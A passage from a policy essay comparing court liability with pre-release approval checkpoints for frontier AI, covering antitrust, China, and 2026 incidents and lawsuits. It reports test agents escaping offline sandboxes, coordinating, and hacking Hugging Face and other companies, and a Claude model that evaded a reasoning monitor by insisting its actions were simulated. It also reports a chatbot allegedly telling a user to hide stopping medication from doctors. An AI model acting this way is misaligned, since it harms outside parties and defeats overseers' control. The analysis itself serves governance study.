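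Exempting followers would also make winning the race less valuable. If the exemption cut the value of a lead from $500 million to $200 million, an L of $300 million would be enough to make both labs wait. But a less careful company might reach the frontier sooner.

### Antitrust law

Labs could agree to wait together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to hold back better products, their customers may get less for their money, much as they would under price-fixing.

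Concern for safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, so competitors can't justify restricting it by arguing that it is dangerous. Courts are more lenient towards agreements on technical standards, so a common safety test would probably be easier to defend than a common limit on the speed of development.

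Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the waiver he requested would only need governments to permit the labs' safety talks, not take part in them.

OpenAI took a different view. Two days later, Altman said the company wouldn't wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Lehane, who saw no current need for a waiver, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

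On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They present Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The engineers' case means the plaintiffs don't need to claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they haven't made that claim.

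The suit could easily fail. Companies can legally copy one another if each decides independently, and an executive who praises a rival's essay hasn't necessarily agreed to anything. Much depends on what the labs discussed during those several weeks. But the suit is awkward for Sacks, who had told the labs that they could agree not to build superintelligence even if antitrust law wasn't suspended. Within a week, they were facing a claim that they had agreed to much less.

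A statute avoids this problem because developers don't have to agree on anything if Congress orders every frontier developer to wait. They can also lobby for the law together, because the Supreme Court has generally protected joint petitions to the government since 1961. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

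A waiver would do less than a statute. It would let the two labs in the game promise to wait, but if L is $300 million, each lab would still gain $200 million by breaking its promise. An American waiver also wouldn't protect the labs in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that its only safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

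Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei's readiness to support binding limits that would apply to Anthropic is some evidence against that. But permission to talk without officials present would be hard to police, because companies discussing when a model will be safe to release are also discussing when a competing product will go on sale. A better exemption would require an official in the room and a record of what the companies said.

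### Foreign developers and open weights

Neither tool works on a developer that American authorities can't reach, but they have different limits. Liability requires a court with authority over the developer, and the victim then has to find assets that the court can seize. A foreign developer with American offices or paying customers has something to lose, but one with neither can ignore the judgment unless a court in its own country will enforce it.

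Victims have sometimes succeeded against a reluctant foreign company. After homeowners sued over corrosive Chinese drywall, the manufacturer Taishan at first did not appear in court. In 2014, a federal judge barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case, and in 2019 it agreed to pay about $248 million. The threat of losing the American market worked, but the case took about ten years, and AI developers might produce dozens of models in that time.

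A checkpoint depends on a government's control over what happens inside its borders. American officials can inspect a training run in Virginia but not one in Shenzhen. They can stop a foreign developer from selling its model to Americans, or forbid American cloud companies to host it, without first finding the developer's assets. But they can't stop the developer from using the model at home to build a better one, and a ban on sales doesn't protect an American hospital from an agent that someone runs abroad.

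Both tools are weaker once a developer has published a model's weights. An agency can stop an American company from publishing them, and victims can sue the company afterwards, but neither an agency nor a court can recall copies that others have already downloaded. If the developer is abroad and has no American assets, the most practical targets for regulators and plaintiffs are the companies that offer its model to American users.

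*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Chinese developers give away their models' weights and sell services around them. Officials could regulate those services, because paying customers need contracts and usually a company to run the model. A law could require approval before an American host offers such a model, or make the host liable for harm. Either approach would do little about people who download the weights and run them privately.

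If American law makes two labs wait, a third lab abroad, beyond the reach of both liability and checkpoints, can still release and take some of their customers. The wait still stops the American labs from racing each other, but it no longer removes the whole lead that comes from releasing first.

### Slowing down while China continues

Sacks raised this objection in August. According to Fortune, he said an approval agency would create long queues and "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". The objection also applies to liability, the tool he prefers, because Chinese competitors would gain the same advantage if lawsuits made American labs cautious enough to slow down.

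Some writers think the danger of losing the race to China is exaggerated. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect pacing to hand China victory misread China's capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1–2% to the cost of training. If America started with ten times China's computing power, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's.

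That is a good answer to complaints about the cost of testing, but it doesn't settle the question of pacing, because a compulsory wait takes time rather than money. Suppose American labs are 180 days ahead and a 90-day wait sets them back 27 days in each generation, as in the earlier example where staff kept working with the previous model. If Chinese labs kept their present speed, they would catch up after six or seven generations. If all American work stopped during each wait, they would catch up after two.

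However, Chinese labs might not keep up their present speed. Anthropic says they stay close to the frontier partly through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If so, an American lab that delayed its releases would also slow the Chinese labs behind it.

The surest way to avoid losing the lead would be for China to slow down too. Governments deciding whether to race face something like the labs' game, where L is the harm each expects its own AI to do to its country. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. But in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei thought that if the two countries were evenly matched, both would rationally keep going because of AI's economic and military value, unless there was very strong evidence of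 danger. They disagree largely about how large L is compared with the prize, and the break-ins of 2026 should have raised both governments' estimates of L.

No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so they would need an agreement that each could check. A checkpoint would help the United States make one, because a president could promise that American labs will wait 90 days before using a new model for research, and inspectors could look for violations. Beijing would put much less value on a promise that American juries will award large damages.

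Amodei wants such an agreement, but he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. In LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that these aims conflict. Without a deal, China can work on better algorithms and hope for a breakthrough that makes up for its shortage of chips. If it agreed to a ban on using AI to improve AI while the chip controls stayed, it would give up that chance and still have fewer chips, so it would be better off refusing.

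Under one proposed trade, China would accept limits on AI that builds AI, and the United States would let China buy chips on equal terms. The proposal's precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal nuclear arsenals because neither would agree to permanent inferiority. The United States would keep its chip controls until China signs, since an offer to lift them gives China a reason to sign only while they are in force.

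Anthropic has argued for trying to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations recommends combining talks with maximum pressure, on the grounds that China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments. Goldstein and Salib could accept pressure as a way to start negotiations. But they reject an agreement that makes the American lead permanent, and their reasoning on that point is convincing.

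But their trade is risky for the United States. If China bought the chips and then broke the agreement, Washington couldn't take them back, and the two countries would be in the neck-and-neck race that Amodei feared. Selling the chips in stages, as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the limits, would reduce that risk. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described two options for American policy, bargaining over technology controls or enforcing them strictly, and considered a middle path more likely. A middle path could easily be the worst basis for a deal, if the controls were too leaky to give Washington leverage but strict enough to convince Beijing that it would never be allowed to catch up.

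## How both tools apply to the incidents and lawsuits so far

Most arguments about liability and checkpoints rely on imagined disasters, but by late 2026 there were some real cases too. AI agents had broken into several companies' computers during tests, and families had sued over deaths they blamed on chatbots.

### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to get online and leave messages for one another. Some then looked for help with their tasks on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, ran their own programs on dozens of its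 servers, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face suffered most of the harm, though Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had hacked four other services.

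Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI published a technical report in August, but its summary of the findings mentions no payment.

State officials were more aggressive. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had joined other states in a letter demanding answers, announced a subpoena on 24 August. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about its products' safety, but also cite its admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The break-in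 has therefore reached court even though Hugging Face didn't sue.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents that the company found by searching 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which the first search had missed. In each incident, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed that the model did have internet access.

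| Model | What it did | Who suffered the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | The owners of those systems |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | That company |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed | Mainly a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used |
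| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it recognized that the target was real | That company |

Anthropic regularly runs tests like these before it releases a model, so all four models were probably unreleased at the time. At least two of the affected companies hadn't detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected, but its accounts of the incidents don't mention any payment or lawsuit.

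### Which tools would have applied to the break-ins

| Tool | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before release | Not at all | Not at all |
| Checkpoint before internal use, if it covered tests | Before the harm, but inspectors might have missed the flaws | Before the harm, and inspectors would probably have found the open connection |
| Negligence | After the harm, with disputes over both carelessness and the type of loss | After the harm, with a dispute mainly over the type of loss |
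| Strict liability, if a court or legislature extended it to AI testing | After the harm, with a dispute over the type of loss | After the harm, with a dispute over the type of loss |

A checkpoint before release could even have led to more incidents, because a developer that has to prove its models safe must run more tests of this kind. Incidents can also happen when governments run the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before the unauthorized actions the institute reported in August.

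A checkpoint before internal use would have helped only if the law counted testing as internal use and set conditions for the tests. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days wouldn't have applied, because it would restrict using a new model to build better ones, not testing what it can do. In Anthropic's case, an inspector who tried to open a website from the test machines could have found the problem in minutes.

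OpenAI's case is harder. The company had tested its barriers, and the agents got past them through flaws nobody knew about, so an inspector might well have approved the barriers. Monitoring would probably have helped more. OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehavior but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

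Anthropic found that its new software for reading models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model kept reasoning that everything was simulated and the software accepted this. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better. A law that simply required "monitoring" might therefore not have stopped the worst of Anthropic's four incidents.

Negligence law already applies, and Anthropic would struggle to rebut a claim that it was careless. It has acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests live would have helped. Hugging Face could point out that an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI could reply that it had tested its barriers and that its precautions were no worse than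 its rivals', since Anthropic and Meta had similar accidents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes.

The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because these companies mainly lost privacy, staff time and control of their credentials rather than property. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted may have the best claim, but American courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

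Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove a loss. The current strict liability laws and proposals would not have covered any of the five incidents. The ARCH Act applies only to catastrophes, the new European rules don't compensate companies, and American product liability generally requires someone to have sold or distributed a product.

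Even a successful lawsuit would probably be cheap for the developer. If Hugging Face proved a loss of $10 million (an invented figure), the damages would be 2% of the $500 million that early release was worth in the previous example. Weil's near-miss damages would raise the sum, but a court can't award them if the victim doesn't sue.

OpenAI slowed down after the incident. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it had delayed the release of its Astra model. No checkpoint required OpenAI to slow down, and the damages it might have owed Hugging Face are unlikely to explain the decision. OpenAI described the incident as a warning shot. Bad publicity and attention from state officials may also have influenced the company.

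The incidents also support Ramakrishnan's concern that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for dangers. At least two of Anthropic's victims might never have learned they had a possible claim if the company hadn't searched its records, and eight states are now using OpenAI's published admissions against it. Both companies disclosed a good deal anyway, but other developers have now seen that such disclosures can help plaintiffs.

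### How long the chatbot lawsuits have taken

Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots began earlier, so they give some idea of how quickly liability works. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine made similar claims against OpenAI, including wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

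The more recent suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026).

| Case | Death | Lawsuit | Result so far | Main change to the product |
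|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; companies agreed to settle in January 2026 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | August 2025 | No verdict or settlement | OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 |
| Wan's parents | February 2026 | October 2026 | No verdict or settlement | OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 |

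The families took between four and nine months to sue. In *Garcia*, the first major ruling came about 15 months after the death and the settlement about 22 months after it. If a generation of models takes 120 days, as in the earlier example, the ruling came nearly four generations after the death and the settlement between five and six. *Raine* is still unresolved five generations after the death.

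Real product launches follow a similar pattern. The Raines sued over GPT-4o 19 days after OpenAI released GPT-5. By July 2026, the case was still unresolved, and OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

In the Wan case, OpenAI removed GPT-4o more than eight months before the lawsuit. Ghosts in the Machine's *ChatGPT Coached Her Off the Pills, Suit Says* (2026) notes that the removal came the day after the user died, but that OpenAI had already scheduled it. Neither her death nor her parents' suit can explain the decision, though earlier lawsuits over the same model might have contributed.

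The ruling in *Garcia* is useful to other plaintiffs because the judge allowed product liability claims over the app's design and wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. But the case settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or an appeals court could review the ruling, so developers still have little basis for estimating future damages.

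Some evidence supports Hawley's view that the threat of a lawsuit works before any judgment. Character.AI announced new safety measures at about the time Garcia sued, and OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Its parental controls followed about a month later. Liability is fast when measured by how soon companies first reacted to a suit.

It is hard to know how much fear of damages drove these changes, because the cases also brought terrible publicity. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired. The companies made the changes after the deaths, so the earlier threat of lawsuits had not been enough to prevent those deaths. It may have prevented others, but deaths that were prevented would not appear in a court record.

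These changes did not necessarily slow the development of new models. An age limit or a parental control makes a product safer without delaying the next model, so liability could work well for chatbot safety and still do very little for pacing.

A checkpoint might not have protected these users either. Anthropic's proposed federal law would have developers test for four dangers, and bad advice to a vulnerable person isn't one of them. Adding such a test would help, but harm that develops over months of conversation is hard to reproduce in a lab. In Wan's case, for example, the New York Times reviewed 270,000 messages with ChatGPT.

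### Lawsuits that would make a court the checkpoint

Some plaintiffs now want judges to restrict future development. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The eight states that sued in October want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

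After Florida made its request, an OpenAI spokesman said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request probably contributed little to that decision, because OpenAI had already described a pause in August. The spokesman also said that policies should apply to the whole industry. That position serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it is also sound because the labs are racing each other.

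On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the four nonprofits want a much broader order, one that would stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. If they won, the court would become a checkpoint before training as well as before release.

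The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable as people) or superintelligence
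- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

To prove a practice unlawful under this statute, plaintiffs normally have to show that it breaks some other law. That is easier for hacking than for developing superintelligence, which no American statute forbids. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California can include conduct that endangers the health of a whole community. They quote the companies' executives on the danger, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. A judge may find the break-ins, which have already happened, more persuasive than these predictions.

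The nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the companies' models. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue under the same law because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

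The nonprofits wouldn't get damages if they won, because the Unfair Competition Law mainly lets private plaintiffs have a court stop a practice or recover money that a defendant took from them. A win would make the companies stop the practice no matter how much they could afford to pay, so this lawsuit doesn't work like the liability that Sacks and Bessent recommend.

As of 13 November, no judge had ruled and no company had filed a response. The nonprofits could seek a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues and could come much sooner than a verdict. They would have to persuade the judge that they were reasonably likely to win and that waiting for a verdict would do more harm than granting the order.

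A complete halt seems unlikely because the judge would have to decide when development could resume, without a statute that defines a passing test or an agency to run one. California courts can also refuse relief under this law if granting it would draw them into complicated policy that a legislature or regulator should handle. A narrower order, such as one requiring secure conditions for tests of hacking ability, would be easier to write and enforce, and would address the harm that has actually happened.

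Any order would bind only the companies in the case. Amazon and the Chinese developers could continue, and some customers would move to them if the halt lasted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business are also defendants in the *Buist* antitrust suit. If they tried to settle the nonprofits' case by jointly promising to pause, they could strengthen the claim that they had illegally agreed to slow down.

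## Who bears the cost when the tool is wrong

An agency running a checkpoint could let through a model that proves dangerous (a false approval) or hold back one that would have been safe (a false block). A judge asked to halt every frontier developer could make the same two mistakes, since granting the request would hold back some safe models and refusing it might allow the release of a harmful one.

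Under liability, no official approves or blocks anything, but developers can make equivalent mistakes. A developer may release a dangerous model because it expects to pay for too little of the harm, or shelve a safe one because it fears that a court will blame it unfairly. Different people pay in each case:

| Tool and mistake | Victims | Developer | Users | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, false approval | Bear the harm unless they can also sue | Pays damages if the law still allows lawsuits | Lose the model if officials withdraw it | Pay for emergency services and disaster aid |
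| Checkpoint, false block | None | Loses sales | Wait | Pay the testers |
| Liability, false approval | Bear whatever they can't prove or collect | Pays the rest, with its insurers | May pay higher prices | Pay for courts, emergency services and disaster aid |
| Liability, false block | None | Loses sales | Wait | Pay little |

Insurers share the cost of false approvals but not of false blocks, because a liability policy covers other people's claims against the developer, not the developer's lost sales. An insurer loses one premium if it refuses to cover a safe model, but may lose the full amount of the policy if it covers a dangerous one. If the law made insurance compulsory, insurers would therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

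The agency that runs a checkpoint doesn't pay for wrongly blocking a model or wrongly approving one. American law generally doesn't let people sue the federal government over officials' policy judgments, so a developer couldn't recover the sales it lost to a mistaken block, and victims couldn't collect from the agency for a mistaken approval. Officials have other reasons to avoid mistakes, mainly their reputations and careers, but these reasons aren't equally strong for both kinds.

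### Visible victims and unseen delay

If an approved model helps someone attack a hospital, reporters can name the victims and the official who signed the approval. If an agency blocks a model that would have helped chemists find a medicine two years sooner, the patients who die in the meantime will never know that the agency's decision affected them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore block too many models.

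The history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fits this account. Salvador's *Certified Safe* describes how an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. It strengthened the law in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. President Kennedy gave an award to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept thalidomide off the American market, a kind of recognition that officials rarely receive for approving a good drug early.

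But people sometimes notice delay. In the late 1980s, AIDS patients knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and their protests helped persuade the FDA to speed up access. A 1977 essay published by the Cato Institute describes critics who thought the agency approved drugs too readily and others who thought it rejected them too readily, with no obvious way to decide who was right.

AI testers might face more pressure to approve than the FDA does. A blocked model would be publicly known, with a rich developer and millions of customers who could see what foreign rivals were offering. The people who would have benefited from discoveries made with the model would still be impossible to identify, but the developer would have a strong incentive to speak on their behalf. It is therefore uncertain whether an AI agency would be too cautious, especially before its first disaster.

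### How courts make mistakes

Courts also see the visible victim, and they see the case after the accident, when it is hard to judge how likely the accident looked beforehand. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who decided before any flood thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who considered similar evidence after a flood found the city negligent for skipping the precaution. A jury could easily make the same mistake about a developer that skipped a test for a danger that seemed remote.

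Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents* that the risk of being wrongly found negligent can make developers too careful. Suppose a developer has done all the worthwhile testing, and its model still carries $400 million of expected harm. If harm occurs, there is a 20% chance that a jury will wrongly find the developer negligent. Another month of testing would cut that chance to 5% without making the model any safer. The month would save the developer $60 million in expected damages (15% of $400 million), so it will delay release if the month costs less than that, and users will get the model a month later.

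Courts can also set damages too high or too low. Under strict liability, this directly distorts a developer's decisions. Under negligence, excessive damages wouldn't matter if courts always judged care correctly, because a careful developer would pay nothing. But when courts misjudge care, high damages make those mistakes more expensive for developers and worsen excessive testing.

Damages that only cover the loss deter too little when many victims never recover anything. If developers paid for only one harm in four, courts would have to award four times the loss to restore the incentive to prevent harm. Courts would also have to know that fraction, which is hard to estimate because nobody counts the victims who never sue.

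Weil argued that random errors in awards roughly cancel out, which is true for a developer that cares only about the average award. But Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits impose risk on companies and so discourage useful activity, including innovation. A large lab could probably absorb this risk, but a startup might never enter the business if one mistaken verdict would destroy it.

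### An example with 1,000 models

The harm from a checkpoint's mistakes depends on how accurate the test is and how many of the submitted models are dangerous. In a hypothetical case, developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
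| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All models | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

About 70% of the models that the checkpoint blocks are safe, even though the test is right about most safe models and most dangerous ones, because there are 19 times as many safe models. If each false block costs $1 billion, the 95 false blocks cost $95 billion. The checkpoint also averts 40 harms, so it pays for itself if each would have cost more than about $2.4 billion ($95 billion ÷ 40).

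The break-even figure rises quickly if dangerous models are rarer. If only five of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would catch four and wrongly stop about 100, so each averted harm would have to exceed about $25 billion. People who agree about a checkpoint's accuracy may still disagree about whether it is worthwhile because they disagree about how many models are dangerous.

A second test that was as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes would release about 85 of the 95 safe models, but also eight of the 40 dangerous ones. This would be worthwhile only if each harm would cost less than about $10.7 billion. In practice, a dangerous model that passed one test would be more likely to pass another, so the second test would probably release more than eight dangerous models.

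The example leaves out several costs:

- **Testing and delay.** Models that pass also have to wait. If testing costs $50 million per model in fees and delay, the total rises by $50 billion and the break-even harm to about $3.6 billion.
- **Harm that might not happen.** The calculation assumes that every dangerous model would do harm. If only one in ten would, each harm would have to exceed about $24 billion.
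- **Developers' reactions.** A developer might repair a model and resubmit it, which makes a block less costly, or train the model to pass without making it safer.
- **Harms of very different sizes.** An average of $2.4 billion could mean 40 similar accidents or one catastrophe of $95 billion, and the developer could be able to pay for the former but not the latter.

It also compares the checkpoint with doing nothing. Suppose liability alone would lead developers to hold back 25 of the dangerous models and 20 of the safe ones. Replacing liability with the checkpoint would then stop 15 more dangerous models but also block 75 more safe ones, and would be worthwhile only if each additional harm averted exceeded $5 billion.

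Even a checkpoint that passes these tests makes some people worse off. Developers and their users bear the $95 billion cost, while most of the people the checkpoint protects are strangers who pay nothing. Officials could not learn the true error rates from experience alone, because five developers each producing three models a year would take about 67 years to submit 1,000.

### Shavell's four conditions

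Economists usually compare the two tools on four factors from *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983): who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each tool costs to run.

Liability leaves the decision about precautions to the company, so it works well when the company knows the most about the risk. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell supposed that a regulator knows only the average danger across companies and sets one standard for all of them. Companies with below-average risks then take too much care and those with above-average risks take too little, whereas under liability each company adjusts its care to its own risk.

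AI developers have an advantage here because they trained the model, hold its records, and can pay more for experts than the government can. A court can also decide what care was reasonable after the facts come out, which van der Merwe and colleagues consider a strength when technology changes quickly. It doesn't have to predict which tests will matter for next year's models.

However, an agency with so few companies to watch could examine each model instead of setting one standard for the average. It would also see accidents at every lab, and governments hold classified information about biological weapons that labs don't have. Shavell extended his model to cover a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies don't, and that knowledge makes regulation more attractive if companies underestimate the risk.

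The developers' advantage in knowledge also depends partly on secrecy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders see so little of labs' safety work that they can neither verify safety claims nor easily establish liability after an accident. A law can require a lab to show its records to an agency before release, whereas a plaintiff usually gets them only after suing. Developers probably know more than outsiders about the ordinary faults of their own products, but it is much less clear that they know more about rare dangers nobody has seen yet.

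Large technology companies can pay for nearly any ordinary accident, but no lab could pay for the worst outcomes. Ability to pay is therefore a strong reason to use a checkpoint for catastrophes, but barely a reason to use one for everyday harm.

**The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Shavell points out that liability makes use of what victims know, which is valuable when they naturally see how the harm came about. For example, a family can read a chatbot's messages. A large disaster would also attract many investigators, who would have few suspects because there are so few frontier developers.

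Liability depends on tracing an injury to a model, but victims of hacking or fraud may never learn that a model was involved. A checkpoint doesn't require this tracing, so it works better for hidden or widely spread harm, though only if the testers look for that harm.

Liability's main advantage on administrative cost is that courts have to act only when something goes wrong, while testers have to examine every model, including the 950 safe ones in the example. But each case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the time of the people involved cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

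Testing could be comparatively cheap because there are so few developers. The draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for the government's testers. If victims of one AI accident received $1 billion through the courts, the litigation might cost another $1 billion, enough to fund the testers for ten years. But the testers' budget doesn't include the cost of delay to developers and users, which could be far larger, so a checkpoint would be cheap overall only if it were also quick.

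Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents, and that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct regulation. Frontier models pose both kinds of risk, from a chatbot's mistake about an airline refund, which resembles the accidents courts handle every day, to help with a pathogen, which resembles the hazards governments regulate in advance.

### A model with approval, withdrawal and liability

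Shavell assumed that companies or regulators already know the danger, at least in part. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies what happens when everyone has to learn it. In its model, a company doesn't know whether its new product is good or bad for society. It pays for tests, and everyone sees the results. It can abandon the product, keep testing or release it. People learn more once the product is in use, and the company or a regulator can then withdraw it.

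The company earns as much from a bad product as from a good one, so without any law it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. A government can charge the company damages for as long as a bad product stays on the market, order withdrawals, or have an agency decide on both release and withdrawal.

The better tool depends on how much of a good model's benefit the developer keeps. Suppose a good model is worth $10 million a day to society, and a bad one costs society a net $20 million a day. If the developer earns $10 million a day either way, making it pay damages of $30 million a day for a bad model would leave it with a net loss of $20 million a day, the same as society's. The developer would then make the right decisions about testing, release and withdrawal without the need for an agency.

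If the developer earns only $4 million a day, full damages of $24 million a day are too harsh, because it loses $20 million a day on a bad model but gains only $4 million on a good one. If we ignore anything it might learn later, it would have to be 83% sure that the model was good before offering it, while 67% would be enough from society's standpoint.

Damages of $12 million would correct that, because the developer would then receive 40% of society's gain and bear 40% of its loss. But the developer would still pay the whole cost of testing, so it would abandon some promising models too early and release others after too little testing.

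Henry and colleagues find that liability works better than approval when a company keeps most of the benefit, and worse when most of it goes to others. If the benefit to others is large enough, the best policy is to drop liability altogether and set a fairly lenient standard for approval. They see COVID-19 vaccines as an example, since several governments agreed to protect the makers from lawsuits.

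For AI, this returns to the dispute over Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability. If AI models bring large benefits that developers can't charge for, the result favors approval. The economic model excludes the opposite case, in which a developer takes business from its rivals and earns more than society gains. It also assumes that the company can pay its damages and that the regulator wants only what is good for society. Finally, it assumes that harm builds up gradually and stops when the product is withdrawn, which describes a flawed chatbot better than a stolen AI model.

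### A model with overoptimistic developers

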